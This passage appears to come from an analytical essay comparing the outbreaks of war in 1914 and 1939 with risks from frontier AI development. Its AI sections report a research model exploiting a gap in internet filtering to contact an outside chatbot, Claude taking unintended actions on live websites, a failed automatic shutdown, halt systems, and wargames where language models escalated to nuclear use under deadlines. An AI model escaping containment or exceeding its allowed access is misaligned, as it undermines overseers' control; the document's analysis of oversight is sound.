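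Trachtenberg's evidence that Germany tried and failed to keep the war local starts with a diary entry on the German leaders' discussion of 5 July, which records a general view that the Russians would not join in if Austria moved quickly. On 18 July Jagow, the foreign secretary, wrote to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London, that Russia was not ready to fight and that he still hoped to keep the conflict local. Fischer had presented this letter as an argument for fighting Russia before it was too late. Trachtenberg objected that Jagow had instead concluded that an unready Russia would want to avoid war.

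Schuker pointed to another passage in the same letter, in which Jagow wrote that he did not want a preventive war but that Germany must not shrink from one if the opportunity came. Both historians read the letter accurately. As a whole, it describes a gamble, since Jagow hoped that Russia would stay out but was prepared to fight if it did not. Lichnowsky gave him a better estimate on 24 July, replying that nobody could keep the war local once fighting began.

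Bethmann Hollweg's own words are just as mixed. In the first week of July he told his assistant, Kurt Riezler, that action against Serbia could lead to a world war, which he expected to overturn everything that existed. On 30 July he told the Prussian ministers that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". Trachtenberg took this remark as evidence that Bethmann was dismayed. Schuker suspected that Bethmann meant it to reach the Social Democrats, whose support he needed, and gave more weight to a general's diary that described "beaming faces" at the War Ministry after the news of Russia's mobilisation. However, the general was describing soldiers, and the chancellor may not have shared their mood.

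Copeland thought historians should ask how each government ranked the possible outcomes, rather than collect evidence of moods. He gave two rankings for Germany as of late June 1914, one he attributed to Trachtenberg and one of his own. Schuker gave no formal ranking, but his position is clear enough to compare with them.

| | What Germany preferred, best outcome first | What kind of decision it was |
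|---|---|---|
| Trachtenberg, as Copeland set out his view | A local war; a negotiated peace; no change; a continental war with allies; a continental war without them | A risk run for a limited gain |
| Copeland | A continental war with allies; a local war; a negotiated peace; no change; a continental war without allies | A war sought on purpose |
| Schuker | Breaking up the Entente without a war if possible; otherwise a continental war while Germany was still strong | A risk run willingly, with war an acceptable result |

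Copeland borrowed the terms "chicken" and "deadlock" from game theory. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, and both would rather swerve than crash. In deadlock, at least one driver prefers the crash. In Trachtenberg's account, Germany was playing chicken, so a more accurate view of Russia might have made it back down. Copeland's account puts Germany in deadlock. It preferred war, and would have been disappointed only to learn that Russia would give way.

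He rested this on two puzzles. The first was Germany's change of course over Serbia. In the winter of 1912–13, when Austria and Russia had both mobilised troops near their common border, Germany held Austria back. Bethmann wrote to Vienna in February 1913 that Russia could hardly stand by during an attack on Serbia, yet in July 1914 he encouraged such an attack. The second was that Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August although it did not expect to fight there for weeks, and that Bethmann hid the plan from every senior soldier except Moltke. Copeland's explanation was that the German leaders feared Austria and Russia might still settle. When a report came in that day suggesting France might stay neutral, Moltke said that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

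Moltke made his remark on 1 August, when he had already concluded that war was coming, so it is weak evidence of what Germany wanted in June. Copeland himself dismissed the French generals' delight at the prospect of war because it dated from late July, when they thought war was inevitable. The change since 1913 is harder to dismiss. Copeland attributed it to Germany having finished arming, but the murder of an heir to the throne had also given Austria a much better excuse, which could have made Russian restraint seem more likely.

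Proof that Germany planned the war long before the crisis would strengthen Copeland's case, and Fischer once thought he had it. On 8 December 1912 Wilhelm II met his generals and admirals, and Moltke called for war, "the sooner the better". In the discussion published by Cambridge University Press, Röhl says they decided to postpone war until Germany had enlarged its army and widened the Kiel Canal for its newest battleships. Bethmann was not at the meeting. Six days later he told the war and navy ministers that the public must learn nothing of their plans and that he would not tolerate a press campaign. These instructions would be odd if the government was preparing the country for war. Most historians no longer believe the meeting fixed a date, and in 1988 Fischer denied ever having claimed that Germany planned the war long in advance.

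Schuker's account fits the surviving record best. In August 1914 Riezler wrote to his fiancée that the war had not exactly been intended but had been "taken into account", and that it had come at the most favourable moment. Konrad Jarausch's *The Illusion of Limited War* had already called Bethmann's policy a "calculated risk" in 1969. Schuker put it more bluntly in *What Historians Get Wrong About World War I* (Schuker, 2014), where he wrote that the chancellor and the army seized the chance to provoke a continental war, hoped that Britain would stay out, and "were prepared to roll the dice".

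Arthur Zimmermann, the deputy head of the Foreign Office, apparently put the chance of a general war at 90 per cent in early July. At that probability, even a leader who valued general war at −5 would hold back, since he would expect to lose 3.5. If Bethmann had believed Zimmermann's estimate, it would be hard to avoid Copeland's conclusion that he wanted the war. But the diary entry of 5 July suggests that most of the leadership thought the danger much smaller. They probably underestimated Russia, but they knew they might be wrong and accepted that risk.

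Trachtenberg also argued that Germany was not the only government taking such risks. On 6 August, a few days into the war, Poincaré noted that German acceptance of American mediation would be the worst thing that could happen to France, because Germany would come out as strong as before. Schuker replied that President Woodrow Wilson understood nothing of the issues, so snubbing him proved little. Copeland argues more convincingly that Russia was growing and France had every reason to prefer peace until 1917, so French leaders accepted war only once they believed Germany had made it unavoidable.

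### Whether Germany expected a long war

If German leaders expected a quick victory, they may have accepted a risk they would have refused had they foreseen a long war. Political scientists long assumed that they did expect one. Van Evera (1984) described a faith in attack that had spread through Europe's armies and quoted Moltke's endorsement of the principle that "the offensive is the best defense". Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejected this account, arguing that Germany's leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent and knew it would almost certainly be long and bloody.

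There is good evidence that Moltke knew a war could be long and ruinous. In 1905 he predicted that a war against France alone would be a "long and tedious struggle" that would exhaust Germany even if it won. When Conrad asked him in May 1914 what he would do if the attack in the west failed, he shrugged and said that he would do what he could, since Germany had no superiority over the French. On 28 July he wrote to Bethmann of a war that would destroy the civilisation of almost all Europe for decades. Oliver Stein notes in 1914-1918-online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions* that Moltke also dropped the planned invasion of the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could go on importing goods through Dutch ports, a precaution that makes no sense for a six-week war.

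But Stein found that Moltke's predecessor, Alfred von Schlieffen, and Schlieffen's pupils on the general staff expected to beat France quickly. So did the Prussian War Ministry, which assumed that modern economies were so fragile that whichever side lost the first battles would give up. When Moltke pressed for long-term stockpiles, the ministry blocked him. Germany was spending only about 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence, and it went to war with almost no economic preparation.

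The American Interest's *The Strategic Consequences of the World War* (2014) offers a way to reconcile the plans with the pessimism, arguing that Germany had to fight a short war because it could not sustain a long one. On this account, the planners needed a quick campaign in France whether or not they believed it would work. Jack Snyder, whose work had helped establish the older view, replied to Lieber in 2008 in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber), so political scientists have not settled the matter either.

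Moltke seems to have thought a long war would last about two years, but this one lasted more than four. French generals expected to win a short war, so they may have made the worst error about the war's toll.

Lieber's claim about motive is weaker than his claim about foresight, because a government can expect a terrible war without wanting to rule a continent. Copeland accepted that the German leaders were pessimistic but attributed their choice to fear of Russia. Trachtenberg found no direct evidence linking Germany's older ambitions for world power to the decisions of July, and compared the argument to blaming a man's smoking for his death in a plane crash. Schuker answered that Bethmann had a list of annexations ready soon after the fighting began. But governments often adopt new aims once they are at war, so the list is better evidence of what Germany hoped to gain during the war than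 of why it went to war.

Better information about the likely harm from war would probably not have stopped the key decision-makers. Bethmann told the Reichstag in April 1913 that nobody could imagine the misery a world war would bring, and Moltke wept on the night of 30 July 1914 as he predicted such a war. Stig Förster, the historian who did most to uncover the army's pessimism, thought going to war with these expectations looked "crazy". Trachtenberg disagreed, arguing that a power that rules out war altogether puts itself at the mercy of any rival that does not.

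### What Hitler expected in 1939

Hitler chose to attack Poland, but that does not settle whether he expected to fight Britain and France as well.

On 22 August 1939, two days before he expected Ribbentrop to conclude the pact in Moscow, Hitler explained himself to his senior commanders at the Obersalzberg, his residence in the Alps. According to the record in *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief (August 22, 1939)*, published by German History in Documents and Images, he said there was still "a great probability that the West will not intervene", and then that Germany "must take the risk with ruthless determination".

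Hitler argued that Britain had only 150 anti-aircraft guns and could send at most three divisions to the continent. He said it would not risk eight million pounds on Poland after putting five hundred million into China. A blockade would fail, he believed, because Germany could get grain, coal and metals from the east, and France could not attack from its fortified frontier. He called his opponents "small fry" and said he had seen them at Munich. He also said that nobody was counting on a long war, and that he would have called off the attack if Brauchitsch had told him that conquering Poland would take four years. His only fear was that "some swine or other" would propose mediation at the last moment.

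Several differing versions of the speech survive. The one quoted here came from the German high command's files, and the prosecutors at Nuremberg put it in evidence. In *The Obersalzberg Speech, 22 Aug 1939*, a more lurid text, Hitler says he would even have accepted a simultaneous war with Britain, France, Russia and Poland. This text matches the version that the American journalist Louis Lochner obtained. According to Consider the Source New York's *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech* (1947), the tribunal did not use Lochner's version because it seemed unreliable. The historian Norman Domeier has since argued, as Notes from Poland reported, that a disputed record of the speech is genuine. The high command's text is enough to support the case for accepted risk, because it contains both the forecast and the decision to go ahead if the forecast was wrong.

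A. J. P. Taylor interpreted these events differently and thought that Hitler had blundered into the general war. He argued that Hitler was talking for effect on 22 August and expected the pact with Stalin to frighten Britain and France into abandoning Poland, after which he would get what he wanted, as he had at Munich. On 29 August Hitler demanded that a Polish negotiator come to Berlin within a day. Taylor suggested that Hitler ended up in a war because he had started this manoeuvre a day too late.

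Gerhard Weinberg, in *The Foreign Policy of Hitler's Germany* (1980), argued that Hitler regretted Munich because it had deprived him of a war against Czechoslovakia, and that he did not intend to let this happen again. In Weinberg's account, Hitler preferred to fight only Poland but would fight Britain and France too if they came in, since he intended to do so sooner or later. Richard Overy, in *1939: Countdown to War* (2009), agreed that Hitler was set on a war with Poland but stressed how firmly he believed it would stay local. Both therefore disagree with Taylor about Poland, but Overy gives more weight to Hitler's miscalculation about Britain.

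The best-known witness is Paul Schmidt, Hitler's interpreter, who took the British ultimatum to the Chancellery on the morning of 3 September and translated it aloud. In his memoirs he recalled that Hitler sat motionless, then turned to Ribbentrop with a savage look and asked, "What now?" Schmidt thought the look meant that Ribbentrop had misled Hitler about the British. In the next room Göring said heaven should have mercy on them if they lost this war.

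Schmidt was writing years later and could only guess what the look meant, but the scene fits the forecast of 22 August. It does not support Taylor's larger argument, however. Schmidt also heard Hitler say that he had made his generous offer over Danzig because he needed an "alibi" to show the German people that he had done everything to keep the peace, which suggests that he did not want a settlement.

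Hitler misjudged Britain's resolve, but how much the error mattered is less certain. He postponed the invasion on 25 August after learning of the Anglo-Polish treaty, which suggests that evidence that he was wrong could affect him. A week later he attacked anyway. Perhaps he had persuaded himself again that Britain was bluffing, or perhaps he now thought war with Britain quite likely and accepted it. A threat that he believed might have stopped him in the first case, but would have delayed him only a few more days in the second. His remarks about mediation and his claim that Germany had "nothing to lose" favour the second explanation, though a speech meant to stiffen nervous generals is not the best guide to his private doubts.

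### What better information could change for AI developers

The explanation "They did not understand the danger" only partly passes the first question of the transfer test. False estimates of Russian and British resolve helped to cause both wars, but a better estimate does not help when leaders would have accepted the true odds. Berlin went ahead in July 1914 even though Lichnowsky had given it a good forecast.

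Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, raise the same difficulty because they describe the dangers themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks the models to put human oversight first because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* giving governments the power to block risky training, but he opposed a general pause. Anthropic introduced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same month.

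Yet developers do change their practices when they learn of particular failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When training resumed, it ran without a live internet connection. Anthropic reported on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Both companies had trusted a safeguard too much and corrected the error when they found it, but neither stopped building stronger models.

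The invented leaders' numbers suggest where further information would help. A company that would stop if the chance of disaster were 1 in 6, but believes it is 1 in 50, can learn that it is wrong from tests, outside evaluators and prompt incident reports. A company that would go on at 2 in 3 needs a different kind of pressure, such as a law or a liability that makes the outcome worse for the company itself. The same company may fall into both groups. It may be quick to fix a leaking test environment but unwilling to give up the next model, particularly if it thinks a competitor would build one anyway.

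AI also differs from 1914 in that miscalculation is harder to tell apart from knowingly accepted risk. Russia's leaders knew, or would soon know, whether they were going to fight, so Germany was misjudging something that other people could have told it. No government or company knows the true probability that a future model will escape control. Knowingly accepting a risk requires a roughly correct estimate of it. A developer's public warnings show that it knows there is a danger, but it may still be underestimating that danger. It would be more useful for the developer to publish, before running a test, the result that would make it stop.

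## War plans and deadlines that left no time to stop

A leader who discovers a mistake can correct it only if he can still stop what he has started. One of the best-known explanations of the outbreak of war in 1914 is that the armies' railway timetables left politicians no chance to change their minds.

### Routine, loss of control and decision

An organisational routine is a procedure that an institution prepares in advance and follows in a crisis with little room for change. Nobody can improvise the movement of three million men, so a general staff decided years ahead which depot each reservist would report to and which train he would take. Such a routine can narrow a leader's choices even when everyone obeys him, because the staff can offer him only the plans it has written.

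Leaders lose control over escalation when they can no longer stop a series of steps that is widening a conflict. This can happen when an officer acts without permission or a halt order arrives too late. In a deliberate decision for war, by contrast, the leader understands what his order will start and gives it even though he has a workable alternative.

The same mobilisation order can fit more than one of these descriptions, depending on what the ruler who signed it knew. If he knew that it included an invasion, he decided for war, even though a staff officer wrote the timetable. If he didn't know, he went further than he meant to by following the routine. Much of the argument over 1914 is therefore about what the leaders knew of their own plans and their neighbours' plans.

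### The German plan

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Moltke's predecessor, Schlieffen, proposed to beat France first, while Russia was still assembling its army, which would be slow because of its long distances and thinner railways. His memorandum of 1905 described a sweep through the Netherlands and Belgium, around the French frontier fortresses. Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that this was never a real war plan, partly because it used divisions Germany did not have. Most specialists reject his conclusion, and Moltke's plan for 1914 also attacked France first. In 1913 the staff stopped updating its only alternative, a deployment mainly against Russia.

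Moltke's version had five steps.

1. Troops already in uniform would occupy Luxembourg, because the army needed its railways.
2. Six brigades would cross into Belgium without waiting for their reservists and seize the city of Liège within days.
3. Trains would meanwhile carry seven of Germany's eight armies to the western frontier, leaving one to hold East Prussia.
4. The right wing would march through Belgium into northern France and defeat the French in about six weeks.
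5. The railways would then take troops east to meet the Russians.

The second step created the deadline. Because Moltke had decided not to invade the Netherlands, two of his armies had to squeeze past Liège, an important railway junction ringed by twelve forts. He needed to take the city before the Belgians could reinforce it or wreck the railway lines. German mobilisation therefore included an attack on neutral Belgium in its first days, whereas the Russian, French and Austro-Hungarian armies could mobilise and then wait behind their borders.

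Few civilians knew this. Bethmann apparently learned of the Liège operation only on 31 July, four days before German troops entered Belgium. They took the city on 7 August and the last of the forts on the 16th.

### Russia's two mobilisation orders

Russia could mobilise without attacking anyone, but it had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. Sazonov wanted to do this to press Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany, and on 24 July he proposed calling up the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts. General Nikolai Yanushkevich, who had been chief of the general staff for less than five months, raised no objection, but his specialists did. The Warsaw district, which Sazonov wanted to leave out, bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary, and many reservists and trains had to cross from one district to another. The specialists warned that if Russia mobilised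 in part and then had to mobilise in full, the second operation would fall into confusion.

On 27 July Jagow made a partial Russian mobilisation look safer by telling foreign ambassadors that Germany would not mobilise if Russia did so only against Austria. But two days later Bethmann had his ambassador in St Petersburg warn Sazonov that further Russian preparations would force Germany to mobilise. Sazonov concluded that a partial mobilisation would bring Germany into the conflict anyway, with the Russian army only half ready.

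On the evening of 29 July, General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the staff's mobilisation section, was at the central telegraph office in St Petersburg with the signed order for general mobilisation. Clerks were preparing to send it when Yanushkevich telephoned and told him to wait. The tsar had received a conciliatory telegram from Wilhelm II and changed his mind. The order for partial mobilisation went out that night instead.

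The next afternoon Sazonov spent about an hour persuading Nicholas to reverse himself again. Yanushkevich had said that once he had permission he would smash his telephone, so that nobody could cancel the order a second time. Sazonov rang him with the news and told him he could now smash it.

Nicholas telegraphed Wilhelm on 31 July that it was "technically impossible" to stop his military preparations, but that his troops would take no provocative action while talks with Austria continued. The promise was realistic, since the Russian army could have waited behind its frontier for weeks, but Germany's plan depended on using those weeks to defeat France. That afternoon Germany gave Russia twelve hours to halt all its war measures, and the ultimatum expired at noon on 1 August.

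### The Kaiser's order to turn east

Wilhelm signed the German mobilisation order at about five in the afternoon on 1 August. Minutes later a telegram arrived from Lichnowsky in London, who had understood Grey to be offering French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that they could now simply march the whole army east.

Moltke refused. By his own account, written that November, he told the Kaiser that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army of millions, that the arrangements had taken a year of hard work, and that the result would be a disorderly crowd of armed men with nothing to eat. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

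They compromised by agreeing that the trains would keep running west, but the army would not cross the French frontier and might turn east later. Wilhelm also ordered the division at Trier to stay out of Luxembourg, over Moltke's protests. A small party had already driven across and occupied the railway station at Troisvierges, and a second party had to follow to explain that there had been a mistake. At about eleven that night, a telegram from King George V made clear that Lichnowsky had misunderstood Grey. Wilhelm told Moltke that he could now do as he liked.

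After the war General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the staff's railway section, took Moltke's answer as an insult to his department. In a 1925 book he set out how the railways could have taken four of the seven western armies east by mid-August. He had a reputation to defend, and moving troops is easier than supplying them once they arrive. Still, his calculation suggests that the move Moltke called impossible was slow, risky and contrary to the plan, but could have been made.

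Even a fully flexible timetable would not have kept the peace that evening, because Germany had just declared war on Russia. It might have spared Belgium and France if Grey's offer had been real.

### Railway timetables as an explanation

A. J. P. Taylor made the best-known version of this argument. In his illustrated history of the First World War (1963), he wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and he developed the idea in *War by Time-Table* (1969). He argued that governments mobilised to frighten one another, as they had in earlier crises, and expected to negotiate afterwards. Most of them could have done so, but Germany's plan required an invasion as soon as it mobilised. As a result, Russia's mobilisation ended diplomacy, although Russia had meant it as a threat to support negotiations.

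Jack Levy, a political scientist, examined the mechanism more carefully in *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986). He accepted that the size and complexity of mobilisation made the plans hard to change at short notice. But he also attributed their rigidity to officers, who had built the plans around the kind of war they preferred to fight, and to political leaders, who had seldom asked what the plans contained. A staff can write two timetables if its government insists on it, and the Germans had maintained two until 1913.

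Levy's account fits the evidence better than Taylor's because it places some of the responsibility on decisions made before the crisis. It also explains why the civilians had so few options in the last week of July. They could have demanded other plans in 1912, when no enemy was mobilising and there was time for the months of work they required.

Marc Trachtenberg went further in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990–91), arguing that the leaders knew mobilisation would lead to war and chose to mobilise. When France and Russia negotiated their alliance in 1892, the French general Raoul de Boisdeffre told Tsar Alexander III that to mobilise was to declare war, and the tsar agreed. In November 1912 Nicholas II proposed a partial mobilisation against Austria, but his prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, talked him out of it by saying that Germany would respond with war whatever Russia called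 the measure. On this evidence, Nicholas knew that the mobilisation he ordered on 30 July 1914 would mean war. He ordered it because Sazonov had persuaded him that war was coming anyway.

Sazonov's case is less certain. Luigi Albertini, whose history of the crisis is still the most detailed, thought that Sazonov and several other foreign ministers did not understand what mobilisation meant until very late. Jagow's assurance of 27 July gave Sazonov some reason to believe that partial mobilisation was safe, but Bethmann's warning had removed that reason by the 30th. Albertini doubted that the partial order would have kept the peace, because Austria-Hungary would have answered with general mobilisation and drawn Germany in.

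The clearest example of rigid railway plans comes from Austria-Hungary, though they affected the fighting more than the decision to go to war. Conrad had sent his Second Army towards Serbia. On 31 July he asked his railway officers to redirect it against Russia, and they told him that turning the trains round would cause chaos. Much of the army travelled to the Danube, got off the trains, and then boarded again for Galicia, where it arrived too late for the first battles.

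Timetables did harm in 1914 by widening a war in the east into an invasion of Belgium and cutting the time for mediation from weeks to days. But orders to stop worked twice in three days, first when Nicholas telephoned and then when Wilhelm held back the division at Trier. This weakens Taylor's explanation that timetables caused the war.

### The attack that Hitler called off

At about three in the afternoon on 25 August 1939, Hitler ordered the army to attack Poland at dawn the next day. He cancelled the order that evening, after the news from London and Rome. By then columns were already moving up to the frontier in the dark. Staff officers tried to stop them by radio, telephone and car, and William Shirer's history of Nazi Germany describes one landing a light aircraft at the border to halt an armoured corps. The army was more mechanised than Moltke's and had far less time to react than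 his would have had, but it still stopped when its commander ordered it to.

One unit, a German military intelligence party led by Lieutenant Hans-Albrecht Herzner, did not get the message. Its job was to capture the railway tunnel at the Jablunkov Pass, on Poland's border with Slovakia, before the Poles could blow it up. In the early hours of 26 August, Herzner's men attacked as planned and took the nearby station at Mosty. They then discovered that the war had not started and withdrew under fire. A German general reportedly told the Poles that a deranged individual was to blame.

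This was a loss of control in the strict sense, but it did not lead to war. Poland had every reason to avoid one, and Hitler wanted to choose his own date. An accident is most dangerous when a government is already looking for a reason to fight. Five days later, Hitler had the SS create a pretext by faking a Polish attack on the radio station at Gleiwitz.

The postponement even helped the German army, which used the extra days to call up more divisions. Hitler used the delay to try to separate Britain from Poland. On the evening of 29 August he told the British ambassador, Sir Nevile Henderson, that a Polish envoy with full powers to sign must reach Berlin by the end of the next day. This gave Poland half the time that Austria had given Serbia in its ultimatum of 1914. Henderson said Hitler's demand sounded like an ultimatum.

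Halder's diary for 29 August shows where the deadline fitted in the schedule. He wrote that the Poles would be in Berlin on the 30th, the talks would break down on the 31st, and Germany would use force on 1 September. At midnight on the 30th, Ribbentrop read Henderson a list of sixteen fairly moderate proposals, refused to give him the text, and said that they had lapsed because no Pole had come. Hitler signed the attack order at midday on the 31st. That evening the Polish ambassador, Józef Lipski, called on Ribbentrop. Ribbentrop asked whether he had authority to negotiate, and sent him away when Lipski said he did not.

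The army did have its own deadline, because the generals wanted to finish before the autumn rains and regarded 2 September as the last practical starting date. But Hitler could have waited until spring. Moltke's timetable put pressure on the diplomats in 1914, whereas in 1939 Hitler invented a diplomatic deadline to suit an attack he had already scheduled. According to Halder's note, the talks were supposed to fail, which contradicts Taylor's suggestion that war came because Hitler started this manoeuvre a day late.

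Hitler was able to stop in 1939 but did not want to. He had a halt order that worked, a week to reconsider and fresh evidence that Britain might fight, all of which the leaders of 1914 lacked, according to the timetable explanation.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

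Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new procedure in which automated monitors are to alert staff within thirty minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the staff cannot establish within another thirty minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training run at once. Under this procedure doubt is a reason to stop, whereas the general staffs of 1914 treated doubt about an enemy's intentions as a reason to keep mobilising.

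A real incident tested the procedure on 20 September. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitors raised an alert within fifteen minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The August rule would have allowed half an hour. Because a member of staff already knew about the alert, the slow human response is at least as worrying as the failed shutdown.

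OpenAI has since built a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it connects every research job in which a model produces output and can stop that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the output stops too.

If this remedy had worked on the day of the September failure, the run would have ended within a minute of someone deciding to end it. But the 35 seconds start only after that decision. The system cannot shorten the time people spend arguing about whether an alert is serious, and it does not determine who wins the argument. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI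 was rewriting the document by August.

The comparison with 1914 is also weaker than it looks on the second question of the transfer test, whether the same arrangement exists now. Engineers can pause a training run and resume it from a saved copy, whereas a general who stopped a mobilisation halfway would have left his country with a scattered army and an enemy at the border. An AI company that pauses mostly loses time, the use of its computers, and whatever ground its competitors gain. In The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said the August effort looked genuine, but he expected its length and strength to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment.

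So the rules for resuming probably matter more than the speed of the switch. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet a safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay. OpenAI partly followed this approach in September. It said it would resume work only after validating its fixes and finishing further adversarial testing, and it stopped training the model involved in favour of a fresh run. Neither Nicholas nor Wilhelm set any such condition when he changed his mind.

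OpenAI moved further in that direction in late September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under a similar rule, a government mobilising its army would have had to justify continuing each morning. However, the company described full safety cases as something to work towards, and its own managers would judge the documents. A halt system helps when a run's owners want to end it but offers little protection when they want to carry on, which was the difficulty in 1939.

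### Language models in simulated crises

Another worry is that language models advising governments in a crisis will push them towards escalation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

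Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. The results of the 18 games between different models changed sharply.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 won more because it escalated more. Payne scored actions on a scale where 450 is the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is a full nuclear exchange. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in open-ended games but 900 in games with a deadline, where it used tactical nuclear weapons every time. Its earlier restraint had led its opponents to predict more restraint, and they were still predicting it in the final turns.

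Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95 per cent of the games, but this is not the rate of nuclear use. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two occurred when the program added accidents to choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position.

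Payne acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. A game about a regime's survival may lead to desperate moves with or without a time limit. The scoring also matters. A model that was behind on the last turn lost the game for good, so a nuclear gamble could not leave it worse off, whereas a government that misses a deadline still has a country to govern.

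Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* and found much more restraint. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country that the model was advising and some of the wording. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8 and 23 per cent of its answers, and actual use in less than 2 per cent. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used nuclear weapons in all its deadline games but almost never recommended them when it answered a single question.

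Part of the gap arises because Payne counted every game with at least one nuclear strike, while Jensen and colleagues counted separate answers. But a game also gives a model an opponent, a history of broken promises and a losing position. When the benchmark added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear answers rose significantly for only three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Changing the country had a larger effect. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

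The answers also varied between runs. All five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to the same question. With answers this variable and only 21 games, Payne's results could look rather different if somebody repeated the games.

Users may be able to reduce a model's tendency to escalate. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reused the design of an earlier wargame in which models had often escalated, and added two simple interventions that required no technical expertise. Escalation fell substantially throughout the game, and they concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security work were premature. Their result shows that escalation depends heavily on how people set up the model,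 so a careless or aggressive ministry could also make it more likely.

None of this work shows what a cabinet would do with a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and their format did not allow for private messages, consultation with allies or requests for more information. Sazonov had to argue for an hour to persuade Nicholas, who had known Wilhelm for decades and feared responsibility for a slaughter. A simulated leader does not have to resist real ministers or put a real population at risk. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now a model would influence those decisions through the options and assessments that officials give a leader.

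Short deadlines made the July Crisis harder to settle, and a government that consults a language model under a deadline could recreate some of that pressure. It is unknown whether a model that advises restraint would lead to a calmer decision, because nobody has tested this on people who hold real authority. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits before relying on them. This is sensible even if his games resemble no real crisis, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safely passive to anyone who had tried it only without a deadline.

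## The belief that waiting is more dangerous than acting

A deadline puts pressure on a leader only if he fears what will happen when it passes. In July 1914 the general staffs feared losing a few days to an enemy who mobilised first. Many German and Austro-Hungarian leaders also feared that within a few years their enemies would be too strong to fight.

### Pre-emptive attack and preventive war

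A government launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to strike. In a preventive war, it fights now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The two need different remedies. Proof that the rival is not preparing an attack should stop a pre-emptive attack, but it does little to remove the motive for preventive war, since a rival that is peaceful today may have different leaders and a bigger army in five years.

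In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) counted some mobilisations as pre-emptive too, because they set off events that led to war. In his account, the temptation to move first depends on how long a government can keep its preparations secret, how far those preparations change the balance of forces, and how much territory that change would let it seize or hold. If any of these is zero, moving first gains nothing.

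The leaders of 1914 thought all three were large. Joffre warned the French cabinet that once Germany began calling up reservists, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up its own. Russian officers remembered that Austria-Hungary had mobilised in Galicia in 1912 without their noticing. Sazonov hoped to keep Russia's general mobilisation quiet, but the German ambassador stunned his ministry the next morning by bringing in one of the red posters calling up reservists.

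Governments detected signs of most of their rivals' secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and responded within a day or two. Van Evera estimated that no country could have gained a head start of more than two to four days, and judged that the First World War was pre-emptive only "in some modest measure".

### How a shift in power can cause war without any mistake

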